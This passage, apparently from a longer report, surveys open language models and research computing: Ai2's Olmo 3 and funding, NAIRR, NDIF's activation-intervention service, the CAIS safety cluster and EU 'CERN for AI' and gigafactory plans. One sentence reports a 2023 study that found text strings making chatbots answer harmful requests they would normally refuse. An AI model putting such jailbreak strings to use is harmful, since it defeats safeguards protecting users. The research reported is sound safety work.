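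Ettinger and colleagues call Olmo 3.1 the strongest fully open thinking model. That is fair for mathematics, code and instruction following, but K2-V2, an LLM360 model with more than twice as many parameters, did better on GPQA and MMLU. The comparison covers only small and medium-sized models. According to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*, the best open-weight reasoning models at the time included Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. *Olmo 3*, a post from within the team in the Interconnects newsletter, concedes that "these aren't huge models" but argues that fully open models need to be competitive when they are released, rather than copies of what others had 6 to 12 months earlier.

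### What researchers can do with the training data

Ai2 published every checkpoint of Olmo 3, the exact text it used at each training stage, and the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which it selected the pretraining text. It also published samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for researchers with less compute.

One use is to look for the source of something the model wrote. A search can show that a passage was in the training text, and a long word-for-word match makes it likely that the model learned the wording there. The Decoder goes too far when it reports that users can trace individual reasoning steps to the exact data that produced them. To show that a passage caused an answer, somebody would have to train the model again without it, as the Pythia team did when it swapped pronouns.

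Other studies need to count how often things appear across the whole training text. Ai2 points to *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, whose first author, Yuan He, worked at the University of Oxford. A model may accept that Mary is John's mother but not that John is Mary's child. Yuan He and his colleagues traced this kind of inconsistency to how often the names appear in the pretraining text. Without that text, they could have seen the errors but not tested the explanation. Yuan He says Olmo "uniquely enabled" the work because it is fully open.

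The data also helps researchers investigate a puzzling result in reinforcement learning. Some researchers found that rewards unrelated to correctness improved a model's test scores about as much as accurate rewards did. One explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test questions before reinforcement learning began, so almost any further training made it more likely to produce the answers. Outsiders can't check this for models such as Qwen, whose training data is secret.

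Ai2 released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of 7-billion-parameter models that go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The team first removed questions that overlapped with the earlier training text, so if a score rises, researchers can be more confident that the model has learned something new.

### Safety results

Ai2 measured how much ordinary post-training reduces hateful text from the first OLMo. On ToxiGen, a test designed to provoke such text, 81.4% of the base model's outputs were toxic. Fine-tuning on instructions cut this to 14.4%, and further training on preferred answers cut it to 1.7%. The rate was 46.4% for the chat version of the Summit collaboration's RedPajama model and zero for Meta's Llama 2 chat model.

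Olmo 3 Think did less well against its rivals. The Decoder lists overall safety scores of 68.8 for the 32-billion-parameter version, 69.0 for Qwen 3 and 82.7 for Qwen 3 VL Thinking, but does not specify which tests they cover. Assuming higher is better, as it is for the other scores in that table, Alibaba had shown with Qwen 3 VL Thinking that a model of this size could do much better.

In *OLMo*, Ai2 defends its permissive licence by pointing out that similar models were already available. As with Prelude, this is a reasonable argument about misuse, but it does not justify weaker safeguards for ordinary users.

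### The OMAI award

On 14 August 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, or OMAI. NSF contributes 75 million dollars and Nvidia 77 million over five years. NSF's share comes from a programme for research infrastructure that is too large for an ordinary grant but too small to be a national facility.

Noah Smith, who works for both Ai2 and the University of Washington, leads the project. The award also supports teams at the University of Hawaii at Hilo and the universities of Washington, New Hampshire and New Mexico. Ai2 (2025) says that Supermicro supplies equipment and that Cirrascale, which already ran the Jupiter cluster, manages the new hardware.

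None of the announcements separates cash from equipment and services. Nvidia makes the chips, so some of its $77 million may be hardware. If Nvidia valued that hardware at the selling price, the gift would cost it less than $77 million. NSF's share is more likely to be cash, but NSF doesn't break it down either.

At Ai2's price of 2 dollars per H100-hour, the full 152 million dollars would rent about 1,700 H100s for five years, fewer than the 2,304 in Jupiter and Augusta combined. Newer chips do more work per dollar, but the award also has to pay for researchers at several institutions.

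The new cluster went into service on 7 May 2026. It is outside Austin, GeekWire reports, and uses Nvidia's B300 systems. In its announcement, Ai2 doesn't give the number of chips and says it prioritizes efficient use and sharing over raw scale.

Ai2 uses "sharing" mainly to mean publishing what it makes. The announcement describes no way for outside researchers to apply for computing time, whereas the national research resource (NAIRR) shares such time among American researchers. Ai2 argues that companies keep their experiments private, while other laboratories can reuse open ones, including the 82% of work that never ends up in a final model. This is a good argument for scientists who can build on an Olmo model, but not for a group that needs to train a different one.

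In return, NSF expects a set of fully open models that are trained on scientific data and literature and can work with more than text. The first planned applications are new materials, predictions of what proteins do, and fixes for known weaknesses of language models. The project must also train people to use AI in science, including people outside the usual technology centres. NSF's announcement sets no target for safety or alignment.

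The award is legally a cooperative agreement, which normally keeps a US agency more involved than a grant does. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* also mentions a scientific and a technical advisory board. The announcements give no separate terms for Nvidia, so Ai2's obligations to the company are less clear.

Ai2 already credits the project with several models, including Molmo 2, which understands video, and Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Olmo Hybrid replaces part of the standard design and in some cases matches earlier models with about half the training data. Both came out before the new cluster was running, so they are little evidence of what the cluster can do.

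### The departures of 2026

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to ask whether trying to match companies that spend billions was the best use of charitable money. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive.

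Microsoft then hired Farhadi and chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo. By May at least ten former Ai2 staff had moved there, including what GeekWire calls the core of the Olmo effort. Six of the people GeekWire names are among the 30 core contributors listed in the Olmo 3 report. An Ai2 spokesperson described "a small number of departures", which is accurate relative to Ai2's 200 staff but understates the loss to the Olmo team.

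Funding was part of the reason. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund is replacing Ai2's general annual funding with money for individual proposals, and that it will probably favour applied AI over building open foundation models. The fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies. Hilf said Ai2's 2026 programmes were fully funded and the OMAI award was not affected.

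Ai2 has since rebuilt some of the team. Iz Beltagy, who worked on the first OLMo, returned as the Olmo team's research lead. Hajishirzi kept her post at the University of Washington, and Ai2's project page lists her as one of OMAI's leaders. In a May interview on Ai2's website, Clark said that open models "remain fundamental to what we do".

Ai2's later work suggests a shift towards science and smaller models. In November 2026, its *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertised a post on CellOLMo, which will combine an open model such as Olmo with data from single brain cells to study Alzheimer's disease. On 1 December Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter model that searches for information and writes research reports. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* calls it fully open, but Head Topics' *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場*, a Japanese news report,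 says Ai2 built it on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Ai2 published its own code and data for the model, but users can't trace an answer back to the pretraining text.

### One chip supplier and one government

As Allen's money becomes less certain, Olmo depends more on OMAI's two funders. Nvidia provides half the money and all the chips. It also publishes its own open models, and in October 2026 it released new ones for businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Nvidia gains from open models in general because people need chips to run them, so it has reason to keep supporting Ai2, though much less if Olmo runs equally well on AMD's hardware.

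Ai2 hasn't addressed this concern in its announcements. Its best answer would be the first OLMo, which showed in 2024 that the team's code could train a model on AMD chips without losing performance. But the clusters Ai2 has described since then all use Nvidia chips.

The government's aims are also political. NSF presents the award as part of the White House AI Action Plan and says it will help produce open models "that enhance America's global AI dominance". Ai2 has largely adopted this language, promising to help ensure American leadership, though Smith also says the models will be "available to all". So far the two aims have not conflicted, because people in any country can download an Olmo model. If the government decided that strong open models helped its rivals, the aims would conflict and Ai2 would have trouble paying for its next model.

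Ai2 has other donors. In November 2026 Google gave it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The money is for turning one of Google's weather models into an open tool for projecting climate change, so Ai2 can't spend it on Olmo.

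## Shared computing for researchers who study models: NAIRR, NDIF and the CAIS cluster

Ai2 uses its publicly funded cluster for its own models, and other researchers benefit from what it publishes. Several other facilities divide their computing among many small projects, most of which start from a model that someone else trained. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US government programme that gives researchers time on public supercomputers and access to computing that companies donate. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models running so that researchers can examine them remotely. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, lends out a cluster only for safety research.

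### NAIRR: who pays and who gets time

A US government task force presented its plan for NAIRR in January 2023. A year later the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners.

NAIRR gives researchers computing time rather than money. Much of it comes from machines that federal agencies already fund. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,360 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation at five computing centres, fewer than Ai2 had in its two clusters in 2025. Researchers can also use some of these machines through ACCESS and other programmes.

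Companies and non-profits donate the rest. Iowa State University's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit EleutherAI among the first donors. The cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100-hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). At the $2 per hour that Ai2 assumes, that is worth $2 million and would cover the main stage of pretraining for one 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. But NAIRR has to spread its resources over hundreds of projects.

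Donors can also stop giving. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", and all three were still paused four months later.

Everyone on a NAIRR project, including the lead researcher, must work through an organisation physically based in the United States, though most of the resources don't require US citizenship. The location rule would have excluded the Summit collaboration, which Rish led from Montreal.

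Applicants can send NAIRR a three-page request at any time. At least two reviewers judge whether it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team is ready and able to do the work, and whether the requested hours make sense. A committee with a representative from every resource provider then matches successful requests to machines and may change the amount awarded. Decisions take up to three months. Teams have a year to use their time and must make their results openly available. Newcomers can get a small award within two weeks to try one machine for up to three months.

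The matching committee lets donors see what researchers are planning, which is awkward for researchers looking for flaws in a donor's model. Applicants who request only government resources can hide their proposals from the companies, but then they don't get the donated access to those companies' models.

Michael and Middelkoop urge applicants to "show your math". They criticise a sample request for 18,000 hours on servers with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants cited experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours but never explained how these added up to the total. Michael and Middelkoop give an "excellent" rating to a sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on Intel's AI chips, to train a model 200 times in different configurations. They give the same rating to a request for $16,000 worth of OpenAI tokens to answer questions from a scientific website's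 users, although its monthly bill should be $1,375, not the stated $1,335.

These samples are only a rough guide to what a typical project gets, because the committee may grant less than a team requests.

### The operations centre

NSF counted more than 400 research teams in the pilot's first 18 months. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, reports a total of about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states after two and a half years. The pilot therefore added projects nearly twice as fast in the next 12 months as in the first 18.

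The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept it going and on 1 September 2026 announced a permanent successor, the NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center under a five-year, $35 million award.

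NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) does not allow the centre to spend that money on acquiring or running the machines that researchers use, or on holding competitions for new ones. The centre will build a web portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that provide resources. Within a year it must also propose how to take over handling requests. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five years.

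At $7 million a year, the award is modest for a national programme. NSF is giving more than twice as much to OMAI, a single project. It should make NAIRR easier to use and harder to close, but how much computing NAIRR can offer still depends on agencies and donors.

Permanent status also does not protect research on unpopular subjects. Government Executive reports that in April 2025 NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants, including some for research on detecting deepfakes.

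### Whether the safety priority survived

NAIRR began with a call for projects on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The goals included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret, protecting them against attacks, and assuring that a model "aligns with societal values and obeys safety guarantees" (Dillon, 2024, *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*). Projects were supposed to finish within six months.

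That priority lasted only a few months. By May 2024, NAIRR was offering 12-month projects on a wider range of topics, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). Applicants could propose AI methods for scientific discovery or open models for particular uses.

In January 2026, NAIRR's six focus areas still included safety but gave it less prominence. The first combined scientific discovery with improving "AI interpretability, security and trust", and the list no longer mentioned societal values or safety guarantees. NSF also names interpretability, security and trust as the last of NAIRR's four overall goals. A researcher who studies deception in language models can therefore still apply, but has no advantage over one who trains a model to read medical scans.

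Nobody seems to have published a count of how many NAIRR awards went to safety research, but someone could make one from the title, abstract and resources that NAIRR lists for each project on its website.

### How NDIF lets researchers look inside a model

NSF also funds NDIF, through a $9 million grant to Northeastern University. The service runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use NDIF for free. Users register for an access key instead of writing a proposal. They send experiments one at a time, so there is no typical allocation.

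Commercial services such as ChatGPT show users only what goes into a model and what comes out. In between, a language model passes large sets of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. NDIF lets researchers read and change them. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it works, using an example with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The researcher installs NNsight, a free software package, and loads an outline of the model. The outline shows the model's layers but contains none of its parameters.
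2. The researcher writes the experiment in ordinary PyTorch code. In the example, the prompt is "The truth is the", and the code sets three neurons (individual activations) in one layer to 10 at the last word.
3. NNsight does not run this code yet. It records the steps as an "intervention graph", a description of what to read, calculate and change.
4. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF, which has already loaded the model. A very large model is spread over several servers, and each of them receives the whole graph.
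5. NDIF runs the model on the prompt and carries out the researcher's steps at the chosen points.
6. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

With those three neurons changed, the model completes the sentence with the opposite of its usual meaning, for instance "lie" instead of "truth".

Formally, each intervention is I = {C′, G, S}. C′ is the researcher's own calculation, G (the "getters") specifies which of the model's values go into it, and S (the "setters") specifies where the results go back into the model. The graph that combines C′ with the model's computation can't contain a loop, so a researcher can use an early layer's values to change a later layer, but can't use a later layer's output to change the earlier step that produced it.

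A common experiment of this kind is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two similar sentences, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, those activations probably carry the information that distinguishes the two sentences. Reading activations alone would show only that the information is present, whereas changing them tests whether the model uses it.

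### Why sharing a model costs less

The largest language model listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 810 gigabytes and needs eleven 80-gigabyte A100s. A researcher would probably rent two servers with eight GPUs each. At the long-reservation price of $1.90 per GPU-hour, that costs about $266,000 a year, including the hours when the GPUs are idle while the researcher analyzes results.

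NDIF loads one copy of a model for all users, and a single experiment may need it for only a fraction of a second. Users can share the copy safely because their changes apply only to their own request. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon also lets staff examine models on remote machines, but each user needs a separate copy because they can run any code.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared waiting times on NDIF and on a private server. A researcher with a private server has to load the model first, which takes longer for larger models. NDIF already has the model loaded, but sending it a request adds a roughly constant delay. In their tests, NDIF was faster for models with at least 3 billion parameters. They also tested Petals, which splits a model among volunteers' computers. It was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary use but much slower for activation patching, because it had to send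 activations to the researcher's computer and back.

The developers made these measurements themselves, and the savings depend on how often people use the model. A team that could keep sixteen GPUs busy all year would save much less by sharing.

By April 2026 NDIF counted 32 papers using its tools. For a trial reported in *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) installed NDIF's software on a server at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. For about six weeks in 2025, 16 interpretability researchers, chosen from 29 applicants across Europe, used it for activation patching and other experiments on models with up to 70 billion parameters. They rated it 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use and sent more than 700 requests on the busiest day.

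The trial also exposed weaknesses in sharing the server. Models sometimes froze, and large sets of activations took a long time to download. The server had eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each, but two models could not share a GPU. GPT-2 small, which needs well under one gigabyte, therefore occupied a whole GPU. The 70-billion-parameter model used five and an 8-billion-parameter model used the other two, so the server had no room for a fourth model.

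Heithoff and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a European version was feasible, so their results are more informative about the service than about the models.

### Computing reserved for safety research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs, in 32 servers on Oracle's cloud, according to its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. The cluster provides 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, about twice as many as BLOOM's final training run used. At $1.90 per GPU-hour, that would be worth about $4.3 million. CAIS offers the cluster free of charge to people working on machine learning safety and has staff to help them.

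The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) considers the strength of a proposal and what the team has already produced with the cluster, according to its *New Project Approval Form*. Early-career researchers, including people on training programmes, usually get limited access. Jobs need special permission to run for more than 48 hours, and the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. These rules favour small experiments, since one large training run could otherwise hold up everyone else.

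Demand for the CAIS cluster seems to have exceeded supply. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, CAIS gave priority to professors because capacity was limited, and it was not accepting new applications in April 2025.

The Center for AI Safety credits the cluster with supporting "numerous research projects". In 2023, for example, Andy Zou and colleagues used computing from CAIS to find strings of text that make chatbots answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. They developed the strings on open models, but some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots.

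The Alignment Project provides computing and also awards grants that can cover an engineer's salary, which NAIRR's computing time can't. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million and partners that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The project offered grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon provided up to £5 million in cloud credits.

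### What 50,000 GPU-hours can do

The sample NAIRR request for 50,000 GPU-hours gives an idea of what a well-supported project could do. Suppose the hours are on A100s and the team is studying a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the larger Olmo 3. Running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. The table is based on chips reaching 10% of peak speed when recording activations, 20% when fine-tuning and 40% when pretraining.

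| Task | Compute (FLOP) | A100-hours | Share of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record activations for a million prompts of 1,000 tokens | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 570 | 1% |
| Fine-tune the model on 100 million tokens | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 0.2% |
| Pretrain a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 51,000 | 101% |
| Pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.8 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 million | 50 times the award |

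The team could fine-tune the model almost 600 times, enough to compare many ways of adding or removing a safeguard. It could also record far more activations than it could easily store. If a layer outputs 5,000 two-byte numbers per token, that layer's activations alone would fill 10 terabytes. Interpretability projects may therefore run out of storage before they run out of GPU-hours, unless they analyse the activations on the same machine and keep only the results.

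The award would also just about cover one small pretraining run. The third row matches one of the models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment, but the experiment needed at least two models, including one trained on unfiltered text. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model once would take fifty such awards.

### Access to models or the means to train them

NDIF's developers believe that safety and interpretability researchers need better access to large models more urgently than they need the means to train them. The costs in the table support this view, as does Hao and colleagues' finding that only 13% of foundation-model papers focus on pretraining.

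Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also looked at 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on the MMLU exam, where guessing would score 25%. Much better open models were available, so the team suspects that cost and engineering problems kept researchers from using them. Some researchers may also have chosen weaker models because small models are easier to understand and few stronger ones are as open as Pythia.

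A more basic limit of access to open models is that they lag behind the best commercial ones. Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024, and some dangerous abilities may appear only in more capable models. NDIF can't host closed models such as Claude without their owners' cooperation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could run the same software themselves, and *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a way to probe a model without taking custody of its weights.

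Garçon shows that at least one company already has the technology to give its own staff this kind of access. Giving it to outsiders is riskier. Someone who can save any internal value might be able to copy part of the model, so a company would have to limit what users can download. It would also have to accept that outsiders might publish embarrassing results.

Researchers also can't use NDIF to learn how a model was trained unless its developers have published that information. A researcher can find the activations behind a behaviour in Llama, but can't trace them to Meta's unpublished training text. With a fully open model such as Pythia, the researcher could also study checkpoints saved during training, which NDIF can load on request.

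Even so, O'Brien and colleagues could not have tested their filter on a model that someone else had already trained. The claim about access holds for most safety studies, but not for those that test safeguards built into pretraining. Results from small models may not apply to large ones, and repeating the filtering test at the size of Olmo 3 would take two full training runs, which would occupy the entire CAIS cluster for more than two years.

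## Proposals for a joint international facility

NAIRR, NDIF and the CAIS cluster divide existing computing capacity among many small projects. Since 2023, several groups have argued that such allocations are not enough for work on the largest models and have asked governments to build a joint facility. They usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory near Geneva where European countries jointly run particle accelerators. By early December 2026, nobody had built one. The European Union plans up to seven very large data centres, which researchers could use, but it has not chosen who will build them.

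### LAION's petition

LAION, the volunteer group behind the LAION-5B dataset, launched *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) on 29 March 2023. It called on the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to pay for a supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 of the best AI chips. Machine learning and supercomputing experts would run the centre, and democratically elected institutions in the member countries would oversee them. Researchers would have access to the training data and could use the centre to study and improve open models comparable to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the petition.

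The facility LAION proposed would have been very large. Nvidia's H100, its newest data-centre chip at the time, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. At 30% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would deliver 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, about 150 times the compute used to train the larger Apertus model. LAION did not propose a budget, but renting the chips at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $1.75 billion a year.

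LAION argued that open models are safer because many outsiders can look for their flaws and researchers who can see the training data can find out what a model learned from it. It also wanted safety laboratories inside the centre, with security levels like those of biological laboratories. Experts there would do high-risk work under public rules, develop countermeasures and share their results.

The petition was also a reply to an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Schuhmann and colleagues said a pause would hold back public researchers while companies and states continued "in the dark". This is a good argument against a pause that only some developers observe, but a much weaker one against a pause that governments could enforce on everybody.

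openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) records 3,627 signatures, collected over three months, and does not make the names public. It also says the organisers never submitted the petition, though the same page gives a submission date of 1 June 2023, four weeks before the collection ended. The response came mostly from the press and from groups that already favoured open AI. Hahn, in *Open-source AI*, reported the petition as a counterpoint to the pause letter, and Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) found it particularly interesting for the same reason. LAION later made a more modest request to the European Parliament. In LAION's *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe*, it asked for public supercomputers on which European researchers could study open models "under controlled conditions with public oversight".

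### What "CERN for AI" has meant

The most detailed proposals come from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank formerly called the International Center for Future Generations. Its 2024 report, *CERN for AI*, estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The facility would give Europe the computing power to build its own frontier models (those among the most capable in existence). The report lists the benefits as economic performance, security against outside threats and trustworthy AI. *Building CERN for AI*, by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), followed with a blueprint for the institution, whose researchers would have considerable autonomy.

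Unlike LAION, the think tank Centre for Future Generations expects the proposed centre to earn money. In an essay on why the Commission should think bigger, the think tank suggests a shareholder system in which the centre would sell some of its applied work, pay dividends, and share its research and datasets with member countries and companies. Members would therefore have a financial reason to stay, but also a reason to keep valuable results from everyone else.

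*A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* describes a leaner facility, with a small permanent staff who would have access to large-scale computing. The centre would work with leading institutions in Europe and elsewhere, and would prioritise open-source development "when it does not endanger the public".

That condition leaves open who decides what is dangerous, and when. An open centre publishes its models and data, so anyone can repeat its experiments, but it can't withdraw a model after finding a problem. A restricted centre would vet its staff and keep the weights on secured machines. It could do some safety work that would be irresponsible in public, such as measuring how much a model that knows weapons-related biology helps someone misuse that knowledge. Companies might also be more willing to share their unreleased models with it. But outsiders would have to trust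 its findings, and many university researchers would fail the vetting or not want to work under it.

LAION wanted both kinds of work in one institution. Its comparison with biological laboratories is only partly helpful, because biologists usually know roughly how dangerous a pathogen is before they choose a laboratory for it, while developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The centre would therefore have to assign a security level before training, perhaps based on the amount of compute or the subjects in the training text, and publish a model only after testing it. If it withheld the weights, it could still publish its methods.

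### How far the comparison with CERN holds

According to Chatham House, CERN opened in 1954 and gets its funding from its member states, nearly all of which are European. It has mainly provided equipment too expensive for any one group of physicists, above all the Large Hadron Collider, and has mostly kept to fundamental science.

No company sells discoveries about the Higgs boson, so CERN can publish everything without hurting its members' industries, and physicists who want to use a large collider can't leave for a better-paying company that has one. An AI centre, by contrast, would compete with companies for staff from the start. The non-profit Ai2 lost much of its Olmo team to Microsoft within a year of winning $152 million in funding.

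Computing equipment also becomes outdated much faster than a particle collider. The Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008 and is still the most powerful collider in the world. Summit opened in 2018 with V100s. The H100, nearly eight times as fast as the V100, came out four years later, and by 2024 INCITE had dropped Summit from its list. Khandelwal and colleagues priced A100 servers at just under $25,000 per chip. At that price, replacing 100,000 chips every three years would cost about $800 million a year, not counting buildings, staff and electricity, and newer chips cost more.

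The comparison with CERN also depends on how the centre uses its machine. Thousands of physicists can analyse the same collisions, but a GPU-hour used by one project can't be used by another. If the centre trained a few very large models and published the checkpoints and data, many researchers could use them, much as physicists share collision data. If it divided its time among hundreds of small projects, it would be a larger NAIRR, and the comparison with CERN would add little.

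Supporters of a joint facility who cite CERN tend to mean how it organises science more than its equipment. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that researchers, institutions and companies learn from each other at CERN, and that Europe needs a real research centre for AI on the same model. That is a reasonable case for putting people in one place, but it doesn't explain how governments would keep paying for new chips.

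### RAISE

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea, and the Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in November 2025. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* calls it a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'". RAISE coordinates computing, data, training and grants at existing institutions and has no computer of its own.

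The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* puts the pilot's budget at €107 million, about a three-hundredth of the think tank's estimate for a CERN for AI. EUbusiness reports that €75 million of this is for research networks and doctoral training. Participants at a meeting in Copenhagen told Science|Business that projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. According to a Slovenian government briefing on the call for research networks, no follow-up funding is currently planned. In June 2026 the Commission was still looking for members of an academic advisory board (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

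Separately from the pilot, the Commission plans to spend €600 million of EU research money on computing time for scientists. This could be the part that matters most to universities. At $2 per H100-hour, the money would buy at least 300 million GPU-hours, about 30 times OpenEuroLLM's strategic award. However, the computing time is to come from AI gigafactories, none of which exist yet.

### The gigafactories

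Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and EuroHPC, the EU body that buys and shares supercomputers, opened the competition on 30 July 2026. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) describes two sizes of project, each built in two phases. The required size depends on Europe's most powerful existing AI centre, which has about 25,000 advanced processors, according to Agence Europe.

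| | Smaller gigafactories | Larger gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money for each, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money for each, second phase | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| Processors, first phase | At least 25,000 | Up to 50,000 |
| Processors, second phase | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

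A larger gigafactory would eventually have as many chips as LAION asked for. If the EU supports all seven gigafactories, its share would be €1 billion for the first phase and €4 billion for the second. Member states are to match that, and the Commission hopes private investors will add another €20 billion.

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the committed EU money at only about €1 billion. The rest depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which politicians have yet to settle, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's reporting. Eighteen governments have promised a total of about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico. The Dutch government declined, saying its budget had no room.

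InfoCom's *Γιατί η Ελλάδα βάζει 350 εκατ. ευρώ στην κούρσα των AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that Greece transferred €350 million to EuroHPC on 25 August. EuroHPC may spend the money on other computing projects if no Greek bid for an AI gigafactory succeeds.

The Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC JU then extended the deadline for the smaller projects to February to let governments finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 25 November, it extended the deadline for the larger projects to 30 December. In ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner,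 calls the first delay very regrettable but explains that several countries and companies have to work together on projects worth billions.

El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the Commission still expects to choose the gigafactory winners in early 2027 and expects construction to start that year. The winners have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to begin operating, so some may not open until late 2028. No gigafactory is running today. EuroHPC already shares supercomputers with European researchers and is setting up 19 smaller centres called AI factories, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

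Even if all seven open, they will be businesses that sell computing time. Public money will cover at most 35% of the investment, and EuroHPC and the governments will receive computing time in return. Fakti reports that the rules reserve half the capacity for training models and half for running them, although industry experts put current demand at about 30% training and 70% running. Participants also doubt that enough European companies want to train their own models. Universities want to train their own, but most could pay only with public money.

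Some bids cross borders, which brings them a little closer to a shared European machine. Telia and Nokia lead a consortium that would spread one gigafactory across sites in Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. The design reduces dependence on any one site and would suit many medium-sized projects, but a very large training run would have the same communication problems as one spread across ten campuses.

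### Coordination without a machine

The Trillion Parameter Consortium has taken a cheaper approach since November 2023. It brings together national laboratories, universities, supercomputing centres and companies that want to build very large models for science. Members share methods and plan work together, but the consortium has no computer of its own, so each project still needs time on a member's computer or an award of computing time from outside the consortium.

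Sharing what they learn can save members a lot of effort. The Apertus engineers lost time to a Linux bug that others had fixed three years earlier, and every group in this field has to prepare training text. But it can't make up for missing chips. Suppose the members trained a model with the trillion parameters in the consortium's name, using all of them for every token and the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla paper recommended:

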